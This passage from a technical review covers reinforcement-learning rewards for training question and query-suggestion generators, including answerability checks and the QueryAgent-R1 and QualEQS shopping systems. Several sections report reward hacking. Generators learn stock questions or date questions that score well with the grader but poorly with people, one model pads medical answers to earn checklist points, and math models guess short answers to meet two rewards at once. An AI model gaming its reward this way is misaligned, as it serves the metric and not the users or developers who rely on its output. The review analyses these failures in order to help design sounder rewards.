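On questions derived from SQuAD, training raised the average difference from −5.7 to +0.1 percentage points, still far below the 20.8 points for human questions. On QuAC, a set of dialogues in which a student asks a teacher about a Wikipedia article, the difference worsened from −0.5 to −2.2 points because confidence rose more on the source sentences than on the paragraphs. Scialom and Staiano suggest this happened because their answering model had trained only on answerable questions and because QuAC's questions are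 less factual.

The QuAC results also show that a generator can outscore people on the measure meant to identify curious questions while often asking a stock question that fits any article. When the generator searched more widely for likely outputs, about 80% of its questions began with "are", and one of the most frequent was "Are there any other interesting aspects about this article?" Before any reinforcement learning, the generator scored 8.6 points in the widest search setting, almost twice the 4.4 points for human questions.

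Reinforcement learning barely changed human ratings of the SQuAD questions. Three people rated 50 examples on a scale from 1 to 5. Relevance rose from 2.54 to 2.65, while soundness (whether the question made sense) fell from 3.21 to 3.09.

### Rewarding answerability made questions less answerable

Xie, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions*, compared rewards for fluency, relevance and answerability on HotpotQA, a dataset of about 100,000 questions that often require combining facts from several pieces of text. The fluency reward came from a language model. The relevance reward came from a classifier trained to distinguish human questions from corrupted ones, which the researchers made by taking a question from another document or swapping one name for another. The answerability reward was −log(1 − p), where p was an extractive model's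 confidence in its answer. The reward is 0.69 when p is 0.5, 2.30 when p is 0.9 and 4.61 when p is 0.99, so it rises steeply as p approaches 1.

Workers rated the questions that five versions of the generator wrote for 200 documents, with three workers per question:

| Reward used in training | Fluency (1–5) | Relevance (1–3) | Answerability (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 2.77 | 0.67 |
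| Fluency | 4.07 | 2.78 | 0.61 |
| Relevance | 4.24 | 2.83 | 0.70 |
| Answerability | 3.82 | 2.63 | 0.46 |
| All three | 4.10 | 2.72 | 0.53 |

Training on the answerability reward raised the automatic answerability score but cut the share of questions that people found answerable from 0.67 to 0.46. Training on all three rewards raised the automatic score even more, but the share that people found answerable still fell from 0.67 to 0.53. The relevance reward did best on every human measure in the table, though its small gain in answerability could be due to chance.

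When answerability was the only reward, the generator learned to produce a type of question that the answering model scored highly. Questions asking "what year" grew from 11.2% to 45.0% of the output. HotpotQA contains many questions about dates, and Xie and colleagues think the answering model had learned to treat them as answerable. One high-scoring question asked in what year a book "was born", and another was about "Terry's Store", although the passage described Weber's Store. A sound question about which organization published a magazine scored low because answering it required connecting two facts.

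The answering model answered HotpotQA's questions well, with an F1 of 83.44%, but the reward depends on recognizing bad questions, which is a different skill from answering good ones. When Xie and colleagues compared reward scores with human ratings, the median answerability reward was low for both answerable and unanswerable questions. The relevance reward agreed best with the human ratings. The researchers recommend testing this agreement before training, which requires a few hundred ratings.

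The relevance classifier also caught some false presuppositions, because swapping names produces them. For example, it gave a low score to "Joseph Fourier was named after a man born in what year?" when the passage said that a number was named after Fourier. In this experiment, checking a question's presuppositions improved answerability more than the answerability reward did.

### Known answers against confidence

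Confidence worked better in a narrower task at Amazon. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforced Question Rewriting for Conversational Question Answering*, trained a model to turn a question from a conversation into one that makes sense by itself. "What happened after he was fired?" becomes "What happened after Aynsley Dunbar was fired?", and an existing answering model can then deal with it. They compared an overlap reward with a confidence reward, measuring how well the answering model's picks matched the recorded answers:

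| Version of the question | F1 of the answers |
|---|---|
| Original | 48.95% |
| Rewritten by a model trained to imitate people | 53.60% |
| Same model, then trained on overlap | 54.27% |
| Same model, then trained on confidence | 54.61% |
| Rewritten by people | 54.53% |

Both rewards brought gains of about a point or less, and confidence did slightly better even though it used no recorded answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overlap being less sensitive. Their method compares a sampled rewrite with the model's most likely rewrite and trains the model on the difference in reward. If both rewrites lead to the same answer span, their overlap scores are equal and the model learns nothing from the pair, but their confidence scores usually still differ a little.

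People also tended to prefer the rewrites from the model trained on confidence. In 200 comparisons with human rewrites, they chose the model's version 52.5% of the time and the human version 29.0%. However, the raters were asked which rewrite had more accurate context and detail, which favours long rewrites, and the model added plenty of detail, in one case giving the aviator Charles Lindbergh's landing time to the minute. The reward did not prevent factual errors. One rewrite changed the name of the baseball player Red Schoendienst to "Don Schoendienst".

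Confidence helped here and did harm in the work of Xie and colleagues, probably because their generator had more freedom. Chen and colleagues began with a question that a person had asked, and the model could only reword it. A generator that can choose any subject, as in query suggestion, can move towards whatever makes the answering model confident, such as years.

### Question writers that train with a solver

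Since 2025, solver scores have become common in self-play, where one model writes practice questions and another, the solver, learns by answering them. The aim is to train better solvers, so most of these systems reward the writer for difficult questions. *CompassPlay* (2026) gives the usual formula as 1 minus the share of successful attempts, applied only to tasks the solver solves some of the time. In its coding tasks, *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) gives the writer a reward of 1 when the solver passes some but not all of the tests. Both rules exclude tasks that are trivial or may be impossible. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) also rewards low solver scores and uses a KL penalty to keep the writer from producing meaningless text.

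A writer model rewarded for difficulty can earn a high reward by asking broken questions. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025, Alibaba) guards against this by testing whether each question can be answered. The writer receives an answer, searches for facts about it and composes a question. Simple rules remove questions that are very short, contain the answer or involved no search. The solver then tries to answer from the documents the writer found, without searching. If it fails, the question is discarded. If it succeeds, it tries again several times with only a search engine, and the writer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate on these attempts, so one success in five would earn 0.8.

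The test raised the trained solver's average from 49.5% to 60.0% on general questions and from 36.7% to 41.6% on questions that need several steps. The higher averages come from the version that mixed four unrelated documents in with the writer's own. The researchers added the unrelated documents because a question can pass the test and still be ill-posed. "Who is the earliest-born individual?" has a clear answer only if the solver has been given five biographies. An extra biography can expose that fault, but it is less likely to expose the fault in "Temptations singer", which the writer produced for the answer Otis Williams. The group had many singers, and the solver answered David Ruffin when it searched for itself. Lu and colleagues' scoring counted this as a failure, which raised the writer's reward.

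Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) drop difficulty from the reward in *Dr. Free*, a system from the Chinese video company Kuaishou. They first examined questions from an earlier system, Dr. Zero, which rewards difficulty. Depending on the underlying model, between 84% and 96% of the questions Dr. Zero labelled as needing several steps had their answer in the passage the question writer started from. One such question asked about the fundamental group of a topological group, and the starting passage stated the answer in a single sentence.

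Their replacement extends the subtraction of Scialom and Staiano. A knowledge graph, which is a database of linked facts, supplies a chain of up to three links with a passage for each item, and the end of the chain is the answer. An answering model then reports how likely that answer is, as an average log-probability per token:

gain = score with all the passages − best score with any shortcut

The shortcuts are reading nothing, reading only the starting passage, reading the results of one search, and reading any single passage from the chain. A positive gain g gives a reward of 3 × tanh(g/3), which never exceeds 3, and a negative gain gives no reward. For a question about Lake Ontario, the gain was −0.953, so the reward was zero. When the researchers left out the comparison with the starting passage, the gain was +1.422, which would have given a reward of about 1.32.

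Because the answer is fixed in advance, the writer gets no reward when the model is confident about a wrong span. GPT-4o, acting as an independent judge, could answer 5% of Dr. Free's questions from a single passage, compared with 88% for Dr. Zero and 51% for a version that used the same chains but rewarded difficulty. The wording is still uneven. One of the paper's examples, "Which family of the payload specialist that flew on STS-41-D?", has the same weakness as "who in anglicans ?" because the words lead to the answer without forming a proper question.

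The answering model also has to change as training goes on. When Qian and colleagues kept the original answering model for a second round, the solver scored higher on the writer's questions, but its score on held-out questions fell from 0.36 to 0.24. With an updated answering model, the held-out score stayed at about 0.37. They think the writer had adapted to the fixed model by producing questions that suited it.

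Parts of these designs would suit suggestions, especially testing the model with the evidence provided and subtracting what the user can already see. The difficulty reward would be unsuitable because a shopper gains nothing from a question that the assistant usually gets wrong. A larger problem is that both Search Self-play and Dr. Free start from a known answer and write a question to fit it. A suggestion such as "Which phones under 10,000 PHP support fast charging?" starts from a conversation, and its answer changes with the shop's stock.

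## Running the suggestion through the system that must answer it

A question-answering model that reads one passage can show only whether that passage supports an answer. Executed answerability tests the assistant itself, and a developer can turn it into a reward in four steps:

1. The policy writes a suggestion, such as "Which phones under 10,000 PHP support fast charging?"
2. A program sends it to the downstream system, or to a copy, as if a user had clicked it.
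3. A checker inspects the result.
4. The checker's verdict becomes a number, which serves as the reward.

Running the suggestion through the system takes far more compute than asking a model to judge the question from its wording, but such judgments can be poor. *Assessing the Answerability of Queries in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2024) tested whether models, given a request and a set of function descriptions, could tell if the request was answerable, partly answerable or unanswerable. The best accuracy without training on the task was 46.7%. Newer models would probably do better, but a model that judges only the wording still has no access to the material the system would answer from.

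Developers usually run the suggestions on a copy of the system because training produces so many of them. QueryAgent-R1, the Alibaba system that writes search queries, made three passes over 54,000 training examples with eight rollouts per example in each pass, or about 1.3 million rollouts in total. The copy also has to be reliable, since a search that crashes under load can look like one that found nothing. Sun, Zou and colleagues therefore made their search tool retry failed calls up to ten times.

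The third step is the hardest. The simplest check is whether the search returns anything, which works for a database that filters strictly by price. It fails for search engines that compare texts by meaning, because these return the closest products, however poor the match. A search for an iPhone 15 at 1 peso would return iPhones at ordinary prices. For these engines, the checker needs either a list of products the search should return or a model that reads the results and judges whether they match.

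### Training against a product search

QueryAgent-R1 uses a list of products and writes the query that appears in Alibaba's search bar before the user types anything. The output is a search phrase of under ten words, not a question, and a product search engine handles it.

The policy is Qwen3-4B, a small open model that receives the user's 50 most recent searches and clicks. It first calls a memory tool, which returns a profile that a larger model has condensed from three months of activity. It can then run a draft query on a search tool that covers four million real products and revise the query based on the results. The search tool combines keyword matching with matching by meaning, and another small model then reranks the results using the user's history.

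The reward is a weighted sum of four scores. Two of them cover whether the output has the required format and whether the policy called its tools correctly. The others compare the rollout with what the user did next, according to the logs:

query match = 1 if the query is identical to the logged one (otherwise 0) + word overlap with the logged query

item match = 1 if the search returns a product the user clicked (otherwise 0) + word overlap between product titles

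The overlap is a ROUGE score from 0 to 1. It gives the policy something to learn from in the common case where no rollout in a group achieves an exact match.

Suppose the log shows that a user searched for "wifi 6 router" and clicked a TP-Link model, and the policy writes "xiaomi wifi 6 router". The suggestion contains all three logged words plus one extra, so the query match is about 0.86 if the overlap is an F1 score. If the search returns only Xiaomi routers, the item match comes only from the words their titles share with the TP-Link title. A policy that wrote "wifi 6 router" and retrieved the TP-Link model would get the full 2 points for each match.

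The Xiaomi query loses most of its item reward even if the shop sells several suitable routers. The item reward is stricter than answerability because the search has to return something this particular user clicked. It also depends on logs, which a new shop doesn't have. These clicks are at least better evidence than clicks on suggestions, since the user has seen the product in the results before clicking it.

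In another respect, the item reward is more lenient than answerability. The query "iphone 15 1 php" could retrieve the ordinary iPhone 15 that the user clicked. The item match would then be perfect, even though no phone is on sale at that price. Only the query match would lower the reward, because the user typed a different query.

Adding several scores together creates a problem for GRPO. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with two rollouts and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one rollout fails both checks and the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the other passes both, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are −1 and +1 in both cases, and passing the second check doesn't increase the advantage. NVIDIA's GDPO method normalizes each reward separately before adding them, so the better rollout gets +1 for passing one check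 and +2 for passing both, before a final rescaling across the batch.

Separate normalization doesn't remove every tie. If two rollouts pass only the format check and a third passes only the item check, all three advantages are still zero when the rewards have equal weight. Liu and colleagues also warn that a model often optimizes the easiest reward whatever the weights, and correct formatting is much easier than retrieving a product that someone clicked. They therefore grant the easy reward only when the harder one has reached a threshold. QueryAgent-R1 adds its rewards without this condition, but GDPO still helped. In validation, the share of users for whom both the query and the product matched levelled off at about 0.12 with GDPO and 0.06 with GRPO.

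### What each part contributed

The next table gives results on Alibaba's own data, with 5,000 test users. Each row below "reinforcement learning alone" adds one part to the row above it. The last column is the time within which 99% of requests finished.

| Version | Query matched | Product matched | Both matched | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.037 | 0.084 | 0.025 | – |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 0.032 | 0.102 | 0.021 | 136 ms |
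| + product search | 0.045 | 0.122 | 0.031 | 782 ms |
| + memory | 0.099 | 0.172 | 0.064 | 939 ms |
| + reranking (full system) | 0.177 | 0.261 | 0.117 | 1,973 ms |

Reinforcement learning alone left the joint score slightly below the untrained model's. Giving the untrained model search results didn't help either (0.018). The gain came from combining training with tools, but product search, the part closest to an answerability check, accounted for only about a tenth of the rise from 0.021 to 0.117. Memory accounted for about a third and reranking for more than half. Adding the components in a different order might have produced different shares, since a search tool may be more useful to a model that already has information about the user's tastes.

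The scores also suggest that much of the gain came from predicting better what people would search for. The full system's queries matched the log exactly far more often than the untrained model's, but the share of those matches that also retrieved a clicked product was about the same, at 66% (0.117 / 0.177) for the full system and 68% (0.025 / 0.037) for the untrained model. Among queries that differed from the log, the share that retrieved a clicked product rose from about 6% to 17%, which may be partly because the reranker favours products like those the user chose before.

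Results on public Amazon data give better evidence that a plausible query can be a poor search. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted the recorded query more often than QueryAgent-R1 (0.123 against 0.095), but its joint score was a third as high (0.021 against 0.063). This data has its own weakness, though. It contains no clicks, so the researchers used product reviews instead.

The full system is too slow to run while a homepage loads, because that leaves less than a tenth of a second. Alibaba starts it earlier, when the user opens a product page. People typically stay there for five to ten seconds, so the query is ready when they return to the homepage. A chat assistant might similarly test its suggested questions while the user reads the reply.

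In a seven-day live test on 1% of traffic, clicks on the suggested query rose by 2.9% relative to the existing system, the order rate by 3.1% and the value of sales by 4.9%. The rise in orders is encouraging because people buy after seeing the query's results. However, Sun, Zou and colleagues give no margins of error, and the test compared whole systems, so it doesn't show how much the product search contributed. They also didn't measure how often a suggested query returned nothing suitable.

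### Rewarding the quality of the search results

*Rec-R1* (Lin, Wang and Qian, 2025) uses the accuracy of a search engine as the reward. In its main experiments, the policy rewrites a shopper's query to work better in a product search, rather than suggesting one. The shopper never sees the new version. Training treats the search engine as a black box, so it needs only the ranked results.

The reward is NDCG, a standard measure. A relevant product at position r in the results earns 1 / log₂(r + 1), and the total is divided by the best total possible. With one relevant product, the score is 1 if it comes first, 0.5 if it comes third and about 0.33 if it comes seventh. A rewrite that moves the product from seventh to third place earns a higher reward, whereas a test of whether it came first would give 0 both times. Like QueryAgent-R1, this method needs to know which products are relevant. Lin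 and colleagues took this information from public datasets and propose using recent clicks or purchases in a live shop.

With keyword search on short video game queries, the shoppers' own wording scored 12.44 out of 100. The small model's rewrites scored 19.63 before training and 33.89 after, compared with 26.06 for GPT-4o's rewrites. The trained model also beat GPT-4o in the other three product categories.

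The best wording depends heavily on the search engine. Another experiment used longer queries and the larger version of BLaIR, a model trained on product reviews that matches texts by meaning. Ordinary rewrites from a trained policy scored about the same as the shoppers' own wording in one category and lower in the other three. For video games, the rewrites scored 19.26 and the shoppers' wording scored 24.86. When the researchers had the policy write text resembling a review, training raised that score to 26.51.

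A suggestion has to make sense to the person reading it, unlike a hidden query rewrite, which can take any form that suits the search engine. A policy rewarded only for search results might offer a mock product review as a suggestion. QueryAgent-R1's query match guards against this by keeping the wording close to what people type. For a new assistant without logs, a judge model could score the wording instead.

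### Using past runs without training the model

Spaeh and colleagues, at the software company Celonis, run suggested questions to check whether they can be answered, but don't use the results to change the model's weights. When an agent fails to answer a business question, their system suggests a similar question that the agent can answer.

The agent first runs on a collection of past questions. A language model then labels each run "no workflow", "no knowledge" or "answerable" and adds an explanation, so the method requires no human labels.

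Next, a model masks the specific values, so "How many invoices were processed in September 2021?" becomes "How many invoices were processed in [timespan]?" This masked version, or template, stands for a sequence of tool calls that is the same for every month. The system stores each template with its label and explanation, except in "no knowledge" cases, because a different value might have made those questions answerable.

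When a new question fails, the system masks it too and looks up the most similar templates, up to five that the agent could answer and up to five that it couldn't. The agent sometimes answers one question and fails on a nearly identical one, so the system decides the label by a vote among similar templates. With two successes and one failure, the question counts as answerable, while one success and one failure cancel out.

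A language model then uses these examples to write a new template and fill in the values. It keeps the user's original values unless one of them caused the failure. In that case, it takes an alternative from the tool's response or, if there is none, an example from the tool's description.

One user asked how many days late invoices were paid on average. The agent had no Python tool and couldn't calculate averages on demand. The retrieved examples included a similar question that had failed, with a note that the agent had replied with Python code instead of an answer. The system suggested asking for the total number of invoices paid late, which the agent could answer.

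The researchers tested the method on the two invoice agents and the order agent described earlier. Based on the counts given there, the invoice agents could answer roughly a fifth to a quarter of the logged questions. The order agent could answer about 40%, though the published categories for orders add up to 36 more than the total. These rates are for the users' questions, so they show how much room there was for better suggestions.

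Spaeh and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones. One gave the model the same examples every time, and the other reused the closest answerable template with new values. On all three agents, the full method produced the largest share of answerable suggestions while staying close to the user's question. Fixed examples produced especially few answerable suggestions on orders. About 500 past questions were enough for the method to work well on the invoice agent with Python.

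Reusing templates did worse, which is surprising because the agent had answered those questions before. The researchers attribute this to the agent's inconsistency and think that a model that has seen both successes and failures chooses more conservative questions. The measured similarity to the original question suggests that this caution mostly didn't make the suggestions bland.

The main reservation about these results is that GPT-4o powered the agent, wrote the suggestions and ran the evaluation. If it tends to accept a certain kind of empty answer, both the stored labels and the final scores will contain that mistake.

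This method is easier to maintain than a trained policy when a product changes often. When Celonis gives an agent a new tool, the company can rerun the old questions and replace their labels, whereas a policy trained on the old agent would need more training. But every suggestion requires a lookup and a long prompt. Reinforcement learning moves most of that work into training, though QueryAgent-R1 still searches before it suggests a question.

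### Filtering before the user sees anything

A developer can also leave the generator as it is and test each suggestion just before showing it. The assistant writes more suggestions than it needs, runs them all and displays only those that pass. Suppose 60% of its suggestions are answerable and the app has room for three. If the assistant writes six, and each passes or fails independently, it can fill all three places about 82% of the time. But real suggestions for one conversation tend to fail together, for example when the shop stocks nothing in the category, so the true figure would be lower.

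Running six suggestions in parallel takes little longer than running one, but it uses six times as much compute. Agents that search repeatedly use even more. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google system that breaks a complex question into parts and keeps searching until it has enough material to answer. The assistant can recover some of this compute by storing the response and showing it at once if the user clicks.

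A filter that uses less compute retrieves documents for the question and estimates whether they contain an answer, without writing one. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that adding such a filter raised the F1 score on unanswerable questions from 14 to 47 out of 100. A filter at this level would still make many mistakes. The data company Snowflake applies the same idea to clarifying questions. According to its *Arctic Agentic RAG Episode 1*, Snowflake's system asks only questions that the user's own documents can answer, so that people can check the replies against the retrieved passages.

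Unlike training, filtering gives the generator no feedback, so the generator can't learn to exploit the filter. Filtering also reflects changes to the downstream system immediately. However, few suggestions from a poor generator will pass. Training can raise that share, so the two methods work well together.

### Wrong answers that count as answers

The main weakness of executed answerability is that a system appears to have answered even when its answer is confidently wrong. If a shopping assistant responds to "Can you tell me if it will rain tomorrow?" with an invented forecast, a checker that looks only for a substantive reply will score the suggestion as fully answerable. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* uses this kind of check to decide which questions its systems treated as answerable, with a judge model determining whether the reply has any content or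 amounts to "I don't know".

Systems often respond to unanswerable questions as if they could answer them. In *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), most configurations responded to about 99% of answerable questions but gave an acceptable response to only about half of the unanswerable ones. Suppose 80 of a policy's 100 suggestions are answerable. A system with these rates would answer 79 of those and might also answer 10 of the 20 unanswerable ones. The checker would then count 89 suggestions as answerable, and 10 of those, about 11%, would be errors. Newer assistants may make this mistake less often, but a developer can find out only by testing the assistant with questions it can't answer.

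Reading the whole run catches some of these cases. A forecast from an assistant that called no weather tool is clearly invented, and an empty search result followed by a list of products is suspicious. But Spaeh and colleagues use a model to label runs only for answerability, not for whether the answer is correct. If the agent searches the wrong column and reports the result fluently, the question can still count as answerable. A second checker could compare the reply with the tool's output, as Meituan does, though Meituan's check made many mistakes.

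The check can also reject sound questions. If an agent answers a sound question correctly in 80% of attempts, a single run will mark it as unanswerable one time in five. Taking the majority verdict of three independent runs reduces this to about one in ten but triples the compute. Repeated runs don't catch bluffing if the assistant invents a forecast every time.

### Catalogues that change

An executed check is valid only at the moment it runs. Suppose the only fast-charging phone under 10,000 PHP costs 9,900 PHP, and the seller raises the price to 10,400. "Which phones under 10,000 PHP support fast charging?" was answerable before the increase but now has a false presupposition, because no such phone exists. A policy that earned rewards for this question during training will keep suggesting it, because its weights reflect the catalogue as it was when the developers copied it for training.

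Some of what the policy learns stays true for longer. A shopping assistant without a weather service will still lack one next week, and a search engine that can filter phones by charging speed will probably keep that ability. The templates of Spaeh and colleagues separate stable facts from changing ones. The template "Which phones under [price] support [feature]?" describes something the system can do, while the price and the feature need checking against current stock. Training is best suited to teaching the policy which templates work. The values need to be checked with a search shortly before the suggestion appears, which QueryAgent-R1 can do because it keeps its search tool after training.

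## A complete training system for a shopping assistant

*Quality Over Clicks*, by Sun and colleagues, presents QualEQS, an Alibaba system that has a language model read each suggestion and mark it for answerability, factuality and information gain. Testing every suggestion on the assistant instead, as QueryAgent-R1 does with its search queries, takes a lot of computing, and predicting clicks, as Yin and colleagues did at ByteDance, takes data that a new assistant doesn't have. The first version of the paper called the system Cold-EQS, after the "cold start" of a service that has too little user data to train on.

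The policy is Qwen3-4B, a small model that can respond quickly. It reads the user's message, the conversation so far and a user profile, and writes three suggestions at once. Training has four stages: imitation of another model's suggestions, GRPO with the judge's marks as the reward, a search for inputs on which the policy does poorly, and further rounds of GRPO that include those inputs.

### What the judge checks

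A larger model, Qwen-30B-A3B, supplies the marks during training. Its instructions consist of three rules, each with good and bad examples.

The answerability rule accepts questions about products or the platform, and everyday chat, if a real user would ask them in the app. It rejects subjects outside shopping, such as medical advice, and private matters, such as which flowers someone's girlfriend likes. It also rejects questions written from the assistant's side, such as "What type of product do you want to buy?", because a user who clicked one would be asking the assistant something only the user knows.

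The instructions don't describe the assistant's tools or data, so the judge can only decide whether a question is the kind shopping assistants usually handle. One of the good examples asks whether a rice cooker's inner pot is stainless steel or coated. It passes whether or not the product page gives the material. In Spaeh and colleagues' terms, the judge can catch some "no workflow" questions but hardly any "no knowledge" ones.

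The information gain rule requires a suggestion to refine or add to the original request, and any budget it mentions must include a number. "Are there cheaper phones?" fails because it is vague. But requiring a number adds a detail that can be wrong, and the factuality rule catches only absurd numbers.

### Multiplying the marks

Suppose a user writes "I want to buy a router" and the policy offers these three suggestions, which the judge marks 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure:

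| Suggestion | Answerability | Factuality | Information gain | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you have any Xiaomi routers under 2,500 PHP that support Wi-Fi 6? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Is there a Wi-Fi 6 router for 1 PHP? | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Can you recommend a router? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

QualEQS multiplies the three marks of each suggestion, averages the products over the set and multiplies the result by a score for correct formatting:

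set reward = format score × average of (answerability × factuality × information gain)

With correct formatting, this set earns (1 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 1/3. Averaging all nine marks would give 7/9, a high score for a set with only one good suggestion.

Multiplying the scores prevents a suggestion from making up for failing one criterion by doing well on the others. It also directs training towards the weakest criterion. If a suggestion meets the criteria for answerability, factuality and the third criterion independently, with probabilities a, f and g, its expected reward is a × f × g, so one extra percentage point of answerability adds f × g points. For Qwen3-4B's suggestions before training, a, f and g were 62.1%, 95.1% and 86.6%. An extra point of answerability would therefore have added about 0.82 points to the expected reward, and an extra point of factuality about 0.54. With averaging, each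 would have added 0.33.

The published ablations (comparisons that remove one part of the system at a time) don't include a version with averaged marks, but experiments on long answers show how adding scores can go wrong. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions, using a weighted sum of checklist points as the reward. Its score on checklists of this kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The model had learned to add extra material that earned easy points, which made important advice, such as calling an ambulance, harder to find.

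Grouping the same criteria, so that a group counted only when all its criteria held, raised the physicians' score to 34.9. A single all-or-nothing group with rewritten criteria raised it to 36.9. Using a judge that read the original checklist and gave one overall score worked about as well, at 36.7. The improvement therefore seems to come from not rewarding each criterion separately, and strict multiplication may not be necessary. All of these versions still scored below the untrained model's 54.1.

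Requiring every criterion at once can also fail. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for a response under 200 tokens. With correctness as the only reward, Qwen3-1.7B solved 48.1% of test problems within four attempts. Averaging the two rewards cut this to 13.8%. Rewarding only responses that met both conditions, which is the same as multiplying the two 0/1 rewards, gave 14.2%. Normalizing each reward separately before adding them, much as GDPO does, gave 15.1%.

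In all three cases the model stopped reasoning and wrote a guess of about nine tokens. Before training, only 0.6% of its responses were both correct and short, whereas a bare guess was right about one time in eight, so guessing was the easiest way to meet both conditions. This danger is smaller for shopping suggestions because 53.2% of Qwen3-4B's suggestions already met all three criteria before training, so the policy could earn the reward without a shortcut.

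Li and colleagues fixed the problem by choosing one main criterion and rewarding the other only when the main one was met, which brought the result back to 45.3%. Their method allows only one main criterion, but a suggestion has to be both true and answerable. A developer could adapt it by multiplying the marks for truth and answerability, then giving half the reward for meeting both and half for information gain. "Can you recommend a router?" would then earn 1/2 instead of 0.

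### What a product of zero hides

A suggestion that fails one criterion and a suggestion that fails all three both get a reward of 0, so the policy gets no credit for partial improvement. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) argues for keeping partial credit because GRPO can learn only from reward differences within a group. *SCOPE-RL* (2026), a method for training models to reason, uses a compromise that multiplies the reward by penalties that never reach zero. If each failed criterion multiplied a suggestion's reward by 0.2, one failure would leave 0.2 and two would leave 0.04. The router set would get (1 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 3, or about 0.47.

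A product of 0 also penalizes different faults equally. A false price can mislead a shopper, which is worse than wasting a button on a bland question, but both score 0. A policy that is unsure of a detail therefore loses no reward by guessing, because the vaguer question would have scored 0 too.

Each set of suggestions gets a single reward, so the good suggestions in a set get the same score as the bad ones. If four sets for the same input earn rewards of 1/3, 2/3, 2/3 and 1, their advantages are about −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Training then makes the one good suggestion in the first set less likely, along with the two bad ones.

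The judge's published instructions don't quite fit the formula, which requires three marks for each suggestion. Under the instructions, the judge gives one overall score from 0 to 3, which is the number of suggestions that break no rule, and one score per criterion for the whole set. For the router example, the overall score is 1 and the criterion scores are presumably 3, 2 and 2. The mismatch is harmless if the software divides the overall score by 3, which gives the correct reward of 1/3. If it multiplies the criterion scores instead, the result is 3/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The result would also be 4/9 if a single suggestion had failed both factuality and information gain, although that set is better and the formula gives it 2/3.

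A failed call to the judge can cause a different error. If the training software records a reward of 0 for that set, it treats the set as completely bad, because the rewards here range from 0 to 1. Suppose four sets are all perfect but the judge fails to respond for one of them. The recorded rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the set with the failed call gets an advantage of −1.73. A network fault then makes the policy less likely to write three good suggestions. Retrying the call or leaving that set out of the group would avoid this.

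### Imitating a larger service first

To collect training data, Alibaba ran Qwen-Flash, a fast commercial model, on 5% of the assistant's traffic with only written instructions to guide it. This produced 5,914 training inputs where a user clicked at least one suggestion and 10,535 where nobody clicked.

Sun and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the sets that had received a click. The model learned to reproduce whole sets, including suggestions that the user had ignored. Clicks are only a rough filter at this stage. A set containing an iPhone for one dollar, the researchers' own example of a suggestion that attracts clicks, could pass it. They didn't compare these sets with randomly chosen ones, so most of the benefit may come from copying Qwen-Flash rather than from the clicks.

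Fine-tuning on a narrow task can damage a model's other abilities, so the training data also included general questions and answers. With the proper mix, 50.5% of inputs had three good suggestions after this stage, compared with 46.6% without it.

The fine-tuned model then went through GRPO on the same inputs, with a KL penalty too small to constrain it much. GRPO provides less training signal as the policy improves, because a group with identical rewards provides none. If each set for an input has a 90% chance of being perfect, all eight sets in a group will be perfect about 43% of the time.

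### Finding inputs where the suggestions disagree

The next stage uses the inputs that drew no clicks. Training only on clicked inputs would bias the policy towards the conversations in which Qwen-Flash already did well. The policy writes three suggestions for each unclicked input, the judge scores them, and the system calculates how much the scores vary:

variance = average of (suggestion's reward − mean reward of the set)²

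For the router example, the rewards are 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 1/3. The squared differences from the mean are 4/9, 1/9 and 1/9, so the variance is 2/9. The system picks inputs with high variance, adds them to the clicked inputs and runs GRPO again. It then repeats the search with the improved policy. Performance stopped improving after the third round.

Sun and colleagues describe this variance as the model's uncertainty, but with 0/1 marks it takes only two values. It is 2/9 if one or two of the three suggestions pass, and 0 if all pass or all fail. The search therefore finds inputs with mixed results but cannot rank them. It also misses the hardest inputs, where all three suggestions fail. *VCRL* (2025), which selects mathematics problems in a similar way, likewise notes that variance is near zero for problems a model always or never solves, and highest when it succeeds about half the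 time.

*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows mathematically why it is reasonable to leave out hopeless inputs, and keeps only problems with intermediate success rates. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) extends the idea to rewards based on a judge's criteria. Both methods compare separate rollouts for the same input, while QualEQS compares the suggestions within one rollout, and the two measures can give different results.

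Suppose the policy always writes two good suggestions and one bad one for a certain input. Each set has a variance of 2/9, so the system treats the input as valuable, but every set earns the same reward of 2/3, so all the advantages are zero. For another input, half the sets might be entirely good and half entirely bad. Each set would then have zero variance, even though GRPO could learn a lot from the input. Comparing the rewards of several sets per input would select inputs GRPO can learn from, but it would require more calls to the judge.

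Judging errors also make easy inputs look hard. If the judge wrongly rejects one sound suggestion in ten, independently each time, a set of three sound suggestions has a 27% chance of receiving mixed verdicts. The system will then select some inputs where the judge is unreliable, and further training on them could teach the policy to tailor its suggestions to the judge's mistakes.

### Results on 500 queries

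The test used 500 user messages covering product recommendations, questions about products, questions about the platform and small talk. Strict accuracy is the share of messages for which all three suggestions met all three criteria. The valid rate is the share of individual suggestions that met them. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Strict accuracy | Valid rate | Answerability | Factuality | Information gain |
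|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 36.7 | 53.2 | 62.1 | 95.1 | 86.6 |
| Fine-tuning alone | 50.5 | 68.8 | 82.3 | 95.7 | 86.4 |
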